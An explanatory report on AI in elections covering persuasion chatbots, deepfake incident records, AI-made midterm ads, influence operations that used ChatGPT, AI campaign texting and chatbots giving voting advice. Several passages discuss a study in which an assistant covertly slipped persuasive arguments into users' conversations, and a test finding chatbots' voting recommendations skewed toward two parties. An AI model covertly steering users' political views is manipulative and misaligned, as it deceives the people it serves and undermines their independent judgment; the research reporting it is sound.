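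|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation through an unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Conversation through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Conversation through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| YouTube video | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |

The researchers assumed that the chatbot would keep its full survey effect in the real world but that the video would keep only 1% of its own. The chatbot's cost advantage depends on that cautious assumption. If the video kept just over 2% of its survey effect, it would cost about $48 per persuaded voter, the same as the cheapest chatbot. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, it would cost about $7.

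The researchers were also cautious about the price of advertising. Their figure of five cents per view comes from campaign professionals' estimate of $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election cycle, but the price was $2.70 to $8.10 in Google's own data. The 5% for chatbots is probably too high. When the researchers compared transcripts, survey participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. Hedrih adds that taking part in a scientific study may have made the AI seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would.

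These figures are therefore not enough to conclude that chatbots are cheaper. Running the LLM cost only about five cents per conversation. Nearly all the rest of the money went to advertising, payments to participants and the panel's fees, so even a free LLM would barely change the total.

Chatbots are also hard to scale up. The survey panel had about 110,000 active American users, which would yield 5,500 votes if all of them talked with the chatbot. Meta's platforms have a far larger audience, but hardly anyone there accepted the invitation to talk.

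### Tests in live campaigns

No one appears to have published a randomised test of whether AI texting, calling or canvassing changes votes in a live campaign. Even so, a growing number of campaigns used LLMs to text voters before the 2026 midterms, sometimes to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at Vector Political, which sells these services, said that about 5–10% of people respond to a text and 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more. At those rates, 0.5–2% of recipients would have long conversations. The company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. These figures come from the vendor and measure replies, not changes in votes.

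There is better evidence on ordinary texting. *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (Northeastern University, 2026) describes a national field experiment that measured how text messages affected turnout in the 2018 midterms. As its title suggests, the gain was small. Texts from an LLM might do better because it can answer questions, but the same voters would first have to reply.

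Two randomised studies tested chatbots close to a real vote, but those chatbots were designed to inform people. In one, before the November 2024 referendums in California, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some voters BallotBot, a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident, but the study found no clear effect on their reported turnout or on how they voted.

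Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports a test of a similar guide, based on neutral information from Ballotpedia, with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Those who used it were more inclined to vote and chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences. This suggests accurate information can change some choices without favouring one side. Neither study shows how a campaign's own chatbot would affect voters, because a partisan bot has a different aim and people may trust it less.

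*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes the closest contest with professionals, in which an AI raised more money for charity than canvassers did. But the researchers had recruited the audience, so the AI never had to persuade anyone to start talking.

People may be reluctant to talk to a persuasive chatbot in a real campaign. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them about an issue. It reports a penalty for outreach that tries to persuade and another for outreach by AI. Imagined reactions are a rough guide to behaviour, but a campaign that openly uses a persuasive bot would face both penalties.

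A campaign could run the missing test fairly easily by randomly choosing which phone numbers its bot texts, then comparing the two groups after the election. American voter files record who voted, so the campaign could measure turnout without a survey. Vote choice is harder to measure because ballots are secret. Researchers would have to survey people afterwards or randomise whole precincts, as Coppock, Green and Porter did for digital advertisements.

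### A worked estimate for text

Until someone runs such a test, the formula from the start of this comparison gives a rough idea of scale. The first two rows below assume that 1% of all voters hold an open conversation, in line with the Meta trial and the texting company's figures, and that 40% of the effect lasts until election day. The third row assumes that 30% of voters use an assistant with hidden arguments as heavily as participants in the stealth experiment did. None of the rows subtracts the effect of opponents' efforts.

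| Scenario | Reach | Change in vote among those reached | Share that lasts | Net share of votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation about an obscure ballot measure | 1% | 21 pp | 40% | 0.08% |
| Open conversation about a presidential candidate | 1% | 2 pp | 40% | 0.008% |
| Hidden arguments about an obscure ballot measure | 30% | 1 pp | 100% | 0.3% |

The 21 pp and 1 pp figures come from Velez and colleagues, and the 2 pp figure is roughly the pro-Harris chatbot's effect in the 2024 US experiment. The estimate for the hidden arguments doesn't need to be reduced for fading if the company keeps them running until election day, because the researchers measured their effect at the end of the eight weeks. It also doesn't need to be reduced for people who never saw an argument, because the 1 pp is an average over the whole group.

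On these assumptions, the hidden arguments move nearly four times as many votes as the open conversations, although they affect each user far less. In an election with 10 million voters, 0.3% would be 30,000 votes. But the confidence interval around the 1 pp effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the 0.3% could be anything from a loss of 0.5% to a gain of 1.1% and cannot be distinguished from zero. The 0.08% is based on a much more certain persuasion effect but a rougher guess about reach.

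Opponents could probably offset more of the effect of the open conversations, since any campaign can hire a texting company. To offset the hidden arguments, they would need their own assistant with millions of users, or to expose the company behind those arguments.

### Is attention the bottleneck?

Simon argues that being persuasive is the easy part and getting people's attention is difficult. The results from the open conversations support this. Doubling LLMs' persuasiveness would raise the estimate for the ballot measure from 0.08% to about 0.17%, while reaching 10% of voters instead of 1% with the same conversations would raise it to 0.8%. Reach has far more room to grow than persuasiveness, because few messages could move opinion much further than 21 percentage points.

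In a presidential race, by contrast, an effect of 2 percentage points, of which 40% lasted, would move only 0.8% of votes even if every voter talked with the chatbot. Voters' existing loyalties would limit the result even with unlimited attention. Simon also acknowledges this, writing that changing a view someone already holds is harder still.

The argument is weakest for assistants that people already use. In the stealth experiment, 60% of users saw a mention of basic income, but the effect was small because the mentions were so brief. The assistant had its users' attention but could not keep it on basic income for long without revealing the attempt to persuade them. This obstacle disappears when users raise a political subject themselves. Only 0.7% of conversations on the platform during the treatment concerned the midterms, but that is nearly one for every two participants. Some people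 probably had several such conversations and most had none. The trial on social media suggests that a biased assistant could influence people in these conversations.

Simon further objects, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, that people will discount what LLMs tell them, as they already do with politicians and news media they distrust. But participants in the stealth experiment grew more trusting of the assistant as they used it. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale before the treatment began, and they trusted it more than AI in general. They might have reacted differently to an assistant they knew was run by a campaign or an unpopular company.

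## Synthetic media in real elections: what incident records show

No one appears to have run a field experiment on deepfakes comparable to the eight-week test of hidden arguments. Such an experiment would probably be unethical, because it would mean releasing a damaging fake of a real candidate during a campaign. The evidence from real elections consists mainly of records of fakes that other people made. These records show how often synthetic media appeared and sometimes how many people saw them, but rarely how those people voted.

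### How researchers build the records

Researchers compile most databases of AI in elections from press reports of AI-made campaign material. They decide which cases qualify and record the country, the maker and the apparent purpose. The IPIE (2025) built one from media reports on all 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024, and a scientific panel vetted the results.

Databases of reported fakes omit any that went unreported. NPR (2024) interviewed a trader in Jaipur whose friends had forwarded him AI-generated memes during India's election, and no newsroom can count such private forwards. The most successful fakes may also be missing, because a recording that everyone accepts as genuine is never listed as a fake. Harmless uses are scarce too, since few reporters will write about a party that used AI to translate a leaflet. Each entry also counts once, however many people saw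 the clip.

Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by running detection software over a large sample of posts, as a Canadian team did in 2025. They can also monitor political advertisements as they air and identify those that used AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American campaign advertising, did this in the 2026 midterms. Detection software misses some fakes and flags some real pictures, while ad monitoring covers only paid advertisements.

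### The 2024 elections

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no sign of intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. The most common non-deceptive use was campaigning. Candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to want to improve their material, not to mislead. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. The 39 cases also include parodies and chatbots' wrong answers to election questions, so voters could still be misinformed without any intent to deceive them.

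For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of producing something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database featured a hired actor and used no AI. They also cite fact-checkers' tallies in which cheapfakes far outnumbered AI fakes, by seven to one in the US election, about ten to one in the files of an Indian fact-checker, and more than twenty to one in Bangladesh.

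The cost argument works well for campaigns and governments, which can easily afford a few hundred dollars. It works less well for amateurs, who might not bother if they had to find and pay a willing impersonator. It also covers only the cost of a single fake, whereas AI makes the fiftieth version almost free. Still, the cheapfake ratios suggest that a shortage of tools wasn't holding forgers back in 2024.

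The IPIE's database for the same year contains incidents from 80% of the countries that held elections, and the panel classed 69% of the incidents as having a harmful role. Candidates and parties made 25% of the items and foreign actors 20%, while 46% had no known source. The 69% may be consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's even split, because a candidate's openly artificial attack can do harm without deceiving anyone. The IPIE's press release also describes these incidents as "portrayed as" harmful, so the figure partly reflects what journalists thought worth covering. It does not measure damage, and the panel acknowledges that the effect of any technology on a particular election is difficult to measure.

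The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found almost no evidence that AI affected the results of the 2024 elections it studied in Europe, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. The institute identified 16 viral cases during the British general election and 11 across the French and European Parliament elections.

Counts of recorded incidents are low everywhere. A list that the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, began in September 2023 had 133 entries for the whole world. Kapoor and Narayanan note that such numbers could mean either that deepfakes were a smaller problem than people feared or that the databases have many gaps. Similar totals across lists don't settle the matter, because lists that draw on the same press coverage will share the same gaps.

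### Why so much of it was not disguised

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) sorts this material by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the content promotes someone or attacks them. Much of what campaigns made was obvious and promotional, although the alarm before 2024 was mostly about hidden attacks. In Indonesia, the Golkar party used AI to depict Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Supporters of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, softened his image with a cuddly cartoon avatar, and he won the presidency. Both were plainly artificial, but they were still attempts to influence voters, and a rule against deceptive fakes might not cover them.

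*Generative Propaganda* found that influencers, political consultants and other creators kept their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risk. Whether their content then spread depended heavily on its social context. Kapoor and Narayanan favour a different explanation, that distribution is the bottleneck and AI does not ease it. The difference matters for prediction because limits on distribution will probably persist, while concern about reputation can fade within one election cycle.

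### What detection software found in Canada

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the vote on 28 April. They ran each image through a detector trained on more than five million real and synthetic pictures. It flagged 5.86% of the images. The researchers call all of these deepfakes, but the category covers any AI-made image, including jokes, art and simple logo edits.

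On a hand-checked sample, the detector correctly identified 99.2% of real images and 77.9% of fake ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 6.6% of the images were synthetic and about one in eight flagged images was real. The detector would also have missed more fakes than it flagged real images. These estimates are approximate because the sample included only 163 fakes.

How often AI images were viewed matters more than how many were posted. On X, 7.9% of the images were flagged as AI-generated, but they drew only 0.5% of the views, so the average AI image got well under a tenth as many views as the average other image. Politically harmful ones accounted for 0.1% of views. Most of the accounts that posted many AI images had few followers. Realistic pictures that resemble news photographs, which the researchers call fabricated images, were the exception. They were less common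 but drew more views than the openly political kinds. This fits the experiments in which plausible fakes fooled more people than outrageous ones.

Livernoche and colleagues also found that AI images made up 9.2% of the images posted by right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those posted by left-leaning accounts. Much of the gap exists because Bluesky had few AI images and mostly left-leaning users. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%.

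The study covers six days and three platforms. It leaves out video, audio, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and private messages. Its view counts don't show how many people saw an image or whether they could vote in Canada. Even so, it is better evidence on reach than the news-based databases, because it compares AI images with the other content competing for the same users' attention.

### What a fake would have to do to change a result

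A simple calculation helps in judging claims that a particular fake decided an election. Suppose that 100,000 people vote and candidate A beats candidate B by one point, or 1,000 votes. A fake about B reached 10% of the voters, or 10,000 people. Since each voter who switches from B to A changes the margin by two votes, 500 switches would account for the whole of A's lead. That is 5% of the people who saw the clip. In general:

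*share of viewers who must switch = winning margin ÷ (2 × reach)*

The table gives the answer for other margins and audiences.

| Winning margin | Fake seen by 1% of voters | Seen by 10% | Seen by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 point | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 points | impossible | 25% | 5% |

If the fake keeps B's supporters at home instead of converting them, the required shares double.

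The required switching rate is often higher, because only B's supporters can desert B. If they make up half the audience, a tenth of them must switch in the one-point example. But fakes about a politician tend to circulate among people who already dislike that politician, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who agree with its message. If only a fifth of viewers supported B, a quarter of those supporters would have to switch.

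The average advertisement that Coppock and colleagues tested moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points. A clip with that effect, seen by 10% of voters in the example, would move 70 votes, enough to erase a margin of 140 votes, or 0.14 points. A deepfake may well do more than an average advertisement, since experiments have found that deepfakes damage reputations, but those experiments don't reliably show how many votes one would move. A single fake is therefore a plausible cause of a result only when the race was extremely close or the audience was huge.

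### Three elections that people blame on AI

#### Slovakia, 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with a journalist about rigging the vote. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The recording appeared during a legal pause in campaigning, which limited how far parties and broadcasters could respond. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* describes the general danger of a late fake that is hard to debunk, and the Slovak recording is the usual example.

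Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, then lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five points, after polls had suggested a close race. Pollsters probably underestimated Smer's support throughout, although some commentators attributed the gap between the polls and the result to the clip. Exit polls also put Progressive Slovakia ahead, even though they questioned people who had already voted. If the clip had caused a late swing, the exit polls should have picked it up.

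By the formula, the clip would have needed to reach half of all voters and convert 5% of those it reached to Smer to explain the margin. Votes moving to other parties would have mattered too, since Slovak governments are coalitions. The available evidence cannot rule out a smaller effect.

#### New Hampshire, 2024

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary two days later. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls and hired a New Orleans street magician to make the audio. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, making it took 20 minutes and cost $1.

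The calls almost certainly did not change who won. The state estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 of them, and Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won on write-in votes by more than 50,000. Even if every call had kept one of his supporters at home, Biden would still have won comfortably. The calls could have lowered turnout among the people who answered them, but only if those people believed that the president was phoning to tell them not to vote.

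The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, which was already illegal whether or not the voice was real. State prosecutors brought 13 felony charges, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of those that went to trial. The defence had argued that the contest was not a real primary because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, so the acquittal gives little guidance on how juries would treat a cloned voice in an ordinary election.

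PolitiFact says the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told the site that AI had not driven either of two major false stories in the final weeks of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about the federal response to hurricanes. Both spread through ordinary rumour. But the same article quotes a researcher who thinks deepfakes did help to stir up partisan hostility and cement misleading impressions of candidates, effects that would not show up in a count of changed votes.

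#### Romania, 2024

In the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had polled well behind the leaders, came first with about 23%. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, two days before the run-off. The court cited undeclared campaign funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, which is one reason people remember the case as an AI election.

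The intelligence documents that the government released mainly described a coordinated network of some 25,000 TikTok accounts, payments to influencers, and TikTok's prominent placement of Georgescu's videos without labeling them as campaign material. None of this depends on synthetic media. No fake recording played a part like that of the Slovak clip, and the ruling did not establish how many votes the network had changed.

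The first round also shows how small a shift in votes can change an outcome when many candidates compete. Elena Lasconi finished second and reached the run-off by fewer than 3,000 votes out of more than nine million. A clip seen by a tenth of the voters could have reversed the order if it had moved about one viewer in 700 from her to her nearest rival. Almost anything else in the campaign could have done the same, so nobody can say what decided the result.

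Suspicion of manipulation contributed to the court's decision to cancel this election. That effect did not depend on any voter believing a fake.

### AI advertising in the 2026 US midterms

The midterms of November 2026 were the first American elections in which campaigns routinely used synthetic media in paid advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the group's staff found these ads by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and looking for signs of AI in the ads they were already tracking. They took spending estimates from AdImpact, an advertising data company. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the total had reached 220 ads by October.

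| Wesleyan's count | AI ads found | Spending | Share without a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | – |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | more than 70% |

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a count by the journalism institute Poynter that put the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is so large mainly because 2024 spending was so low. It implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 on such ads that year, less than many spend on a few days of television in one city.

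The $187 million covers showing the ads, not making them, and it includes the full amount spent on airing any ad with even one AI-generated shot. Without AI, advertisers would probably have spent much of this money on airing other ads. It is also a modest part of all campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) lists $463 million in advertising for Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October, about two and a half times Poynter's total for AI ads in the entire cycle.

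*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes uses ranging from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate. An AI-generated picture of a family at a kitchen table misleads voters no more than a staged photograph of hired actors would. No published tally divides the spending into deceptive fakes, obvious satire and ordinary production, so the $137 million total is a poor measure of deception.

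Wesleyan found that 69% of the ads in September had no disclaimer, but those ads accounted for 78% of the spending, so voters saw undisclosed ads more often than the first figure suggests. The true share of undisclosed ads is probably higher still, because staff found some of the AI ads by searching for disclaimers, which turns up only ads that disclose their use of AI. An undisclosed ad was counted only if a journalist or staff member noticed signs of AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blame the lack of disclosure on a patchwork of state laws.

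#### The Talarico video

The best-known deepfake of the campaign came from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the official party body that works to elect Republicans to the Senate. Its video showed a realistic AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, talking to the camera. The fake Talarico read out posts the real one had written years earlier and added remarks about them that the real Talarico never made.

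This kind of video is hard to classify. The posts were genuine, and an actor could have read them aloud in a conventional attack ad without much controversy. But viewers saw a man apparently sitting down in 2026 to repeat them with satisfaction, which did not happen. A fact-checker could approve most of the script because the quotations were accurate, or reject all of it because the event was fabricated.

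A conservative nonprofit also ran AI ads against Talarico, which PolitiFact examined in an article on why campaigns had become less nervous about the technology. Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery was "a really normalizing force". If she is right, the fear of embarrassment that restrained creators in 2024 had already weakened by 2026. PolitiFact also noted that candidates must spend time answering fakes when they could be presenting their own case, even if nobody believes the fakes.

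#### After the vote

Talarico won, though Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. The article also quotes Republican strategists who said after heavy losses that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. By Poynter's count, Republican-affiliated groups had run about 90% of the AI ads. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* describes an Ohio school board race in which three men lost after releasing AI clips of their three female opponents saying outrageous things.

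The election results can't establish that the ads failed or backfired, though FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that they may well backfire because Americans distrust AI. A president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and the president's party ran most of the AI ads. Candidates who are behind may also be readier to take risks, which would make AI ads look worse than they are. Without the fakes, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if they annoyed people into supporting him.

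A better test would compare similar races with and without AI ads, or show randomly chosen voters an AI ad and a conventionally filmed one with the same script. Campaigns already run randomised tests of their ads, so some may know the answer but have no reason to publish it.

The spending totals also leave out media that spread without paid advertising. In California's 2026 primaries, Spencer Pratt became prominent partly through AI videos that showed him and his opponents in scenes modelled on comic books. Fans made many of the videos, and Pratt shared them on his own accounts. Like Prabowo's avatar, they were openly artificial, and they may have done more to make a candidate known than most of the paid ads did.

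### Were the fears overstated?

*Don't Panic Yet*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, argues that fears of AI flooding elections with falsehoods were overblown, and its argument goes beyond the uneventful record of 2024. For those fears to come true, AI would have to increase the production of misinformation more than that of reliable information, and the extra misinformation would have to reach people, hold their attention and then persuade them. Simon and Altay grant the increase for the sake of argument but think most of the extra misinformation would fail to reach people or hold their attention, because voters in a campaign already get more messages than they can take in.

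They also doubt that a lack of supply ever limited how much misinformation people consumed. Most of it goes to a small, motivated group that seeks it out and is already satisfied with what exists, so cheaper production adds little. Better quality also adds little, in their view, because an old photograph with a new caption is good enough for someone who wants to believe the claim. They argue that trust in the source matters more, and AI can't supply that. In their example, a poor smartphone video that the BBC has vouched for will have far more influence than a polished one from an unknown account.

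On persuasion, Simon and Altay rely on large studies of ordinary campaigning. In one, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. In another, removing political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on their knowledge, their turnout or their view of the candidates. A single fake is therefore unlikely to have much effect.

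Simon and Altay's case is convincing for the average fake in a national election, and the Canadian data support it, but it is weaker for exceptional cases. A study of hundreds of ads measures the effect of adding to messages voters have already heard, whereas a fabricated confession released two days before the vote gives them new information, if they believe it. Simon and Altay also allow that AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate, as in many local elections and some legally required pauses in campaigning before a vote. And even if the average effect across a country is near zero, a fake could decide one close race for a school board or a seat in parliament.

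The 2024 record also reflects the tools and habits of that year. If *Generative Propaganda* is right, 2024 was quiet partly because creators were cautious. Two years later, a national party committee was publishing deepfakes of an opponent under its own name.

Almost none of the incident records include the number of voters who saw a fake, and none includes a comparison with similar voters who did not. We would therefore expect to find no evidence of an effect in these records whether fakes had no effect or shifted the vote by half a point in a few races.

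The lack of measurements does not justify alarm, though. The claim that a fake swung an election needs evidence as much as the denial does, and the break-even figures show that in most of the famous cases a fake would have needed a large effect to change the result. An effect that large would usually leave traces, such as a sudden drop in tracking polls or a swing confined to the places where the clip spread.

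Better evidence could sometimes be collected without much difficulty. Platforms record which accounts saw a clip and for how long, and could share anonymised figures with researchers. Survey teams that question the same voters throughout a campaign could ask about a fake within a day of its release. In New Hampshire, researchers with the caller's list of phone numbers could match it to the state's record of who voted, then compare turnout among the people on the list with turnout among similar Democrats who were not called. That would give at least a rough estimate of how many people stayed at home because of the calls.

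## AI-written text in real elections: what has been documented

AI-written text is harder for journalists to find than a fake recording of a politician, which has to circulate before it can do damage. An article written by an LLM looks like any other article, and usually only the voter and the chatbot's operator can see a voter's conversation with a chatbot. The evidence from real elections therefore comes mostly from AI companies, which can examine their own users' accounts, and from firms that sell AI texting to campaigns. Both have commercial reasons to be selective about what they publish.

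### Covert influence operations

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to an Iranian and a Russian influence operation. The Iranian accounts invented seven authors and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles for small media outlets around the world, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, more of them after war broke out between the US and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The British site Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

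The articles were mainly about the war and less about American politics, so only part of this activity could have affected an election. The total also includes pieces that no editor had checked. One of the invented authors posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, in a community section that anyone can use without staff review.

The Russian accounts used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In one, they described impersonating an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had found so far, because a politician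 had responded publicly.

AI-written text contributed little to that result. OpenAI said the Russians used AI for only a minority of their material and took credit for some events they had not caused. They also ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose staff wrote most of its original content themselves, without knowing whom they were working for. The operation got its reach by deceiving schools, researchers and reporters, which people could have done without an LLM.

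Other recent operations also borrowed credibility. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found at least three of its current and former experts on the institute's list of affiliates, and none of them had heard of the institute.

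Operations that relied on their own social media accounts did worse. OpenAI grades reach on the six-category Breakout Scale, based on how far material spreads beyond the accounts that post it. It gave the lowest grade to a China-linked network that posted a false story about stolen ChatGPT data, because it found the posts on only one platform and most drew little or no engagement. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that China-linked posts against American data centres had also failed to spread. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reported the same about articles and posts on that year's US presidential campaign.

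Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told NPR in 2024 that AI helps propagandists produce more material and translate it better, but doesn't solve their main problem, getting it in front of people in a credible way. The Iranian articles of 2026 partly contradict him, because better writing can get an article distributed when an editor decides whether to publish it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to produce a few years earlier.

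Still, the outlets that accepted the Iranian articles were small to medium-sized, and OpenAI reported where the material appeared, not whether it changed readers' minds. Goldstein and colleagues found that people who read AI-written propaganda were much more likely to agree with its claims, at least on obscure subjects. But it is not known how many voters read the Iranian articles.

### AI texting in the midterms

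Campaigns are easier to study than covert operations because some of them describe what they do. A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the LLM takes over if the voter replies. CBS News reports that these systems work from campaign-approved material, can hold thousands of conversations a day, and record what voters care about. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, decided to use such a system although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

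The business was still small. Convos, which sells AI texting, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It hoped for more than 100 in 2026 and had about half that number by July.

The best-documented case involves one of its clients, a group called Defend Our Courts. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, hoping to elect the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that over 1.1 million people received a text and more than 10,000 replied. The sender introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record.

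That is a reply rate of about 0.9%, far below the 5–10% that Vector Political, another vendor, reported for its own texts. Vector may have contacted people friendlier to its clients or counted replies differently. The Wisconsin figure matches the response to the chatbot invitations that Chen and colleagues placed on Meta's platforms, and it is probably a better guide to how undecided strangers respond when a campaign contacts them.

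Under generous assumptions, the conversations moved at most 2,100 votes, or about 0.2% of the people texted. This assumes that all 10,000 people who replied had a full conversation, that it moved their votes by 21 percentage points, the effect Velez and colleagues measured for an open conversation about basic income, and that the effect did not fade. The true number was almost certainly smaller, because many replies to political texts are probably a single word, and it could not have decided the race, which Taylor won easily.

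Ordinary texts may achieve as much. The 2018 field experiment described by Northeastern University found that text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people. If the Wisconsin texts had the same effect, they brought out about 2,750 people, including many who never replied to the bot. The comparison is loose, because the 2018 texts were meant to increase turnout in a national midterm, and undecided voters who turn out may vote for either side. But it suggests that a texting campaign can have most of its effect before the LLM writes anything.

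The vendors and their clients have published counts of messages and replies, which cannot show whether any votes changed. NPR reports that the bots also gather information on what each voter wants, which the campaigns can use in later messages. A count of changed votes would miss this benefit. The information is probably more useful for deciding whom to contact again than for wording the message.

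### Chatbots as a source of voting advice

Campaigns struggle to get voters to reply, but some voters ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about the election. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who used chatbots to research their ballots and to choose a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports one case from the Los Angeles mayoral primary in which Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman. Both candidates advanced to the general election.

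The best figures on how common this is come from *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes Claude. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of American conversations, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%, or about one in 50 of the conversations on elections.

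In a sample of this size, 0.01% is at most 25 conversations, so the estimate is imprecise. At that rate, a service with 100 million American conversations a week would still receive 10,000 such requests weekly.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, about ten times the October share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. Requests for help deciding how to vote were much more common in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests.

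That last finding matters more than the average. If people mostly ask chatbots for advice on contests they know little about, a biased or careless answer will reach them where the experiments on ballot measures showed it can influence them most. It will also reach them shortly before they vote, so the effect will have little time to fade.

Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis in an online newsletter, found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. Anthropic's figures imply that voting advice alone makes up about 0.2% of political conversations, which is compatible with the 3% if most of the advice was about something else, such as dealing with a government office. But the explanations may matter more, since a voter who asks what a ballot measure would do can decide how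 to vote based on the answer, and the chatbot has to select which consequences to mention.

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority asked four chatbots for voting recommendations and compared them with established online voting guides, which match users to parties by their answers to policy questions. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Some other parties hardly ever came first, even when the views in the prompt matched their positions exactly.

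This bias can be unintentional. A chatbot trained on far more text about the best-known party on each side may send left-leaning users to one and right-leaning users to the other. In a country with many parties, that could shift seats between parties with similar views even if no voters moved between left and right. The test used invented voters, so it measured the quality of the advice, not how many people would follow it.

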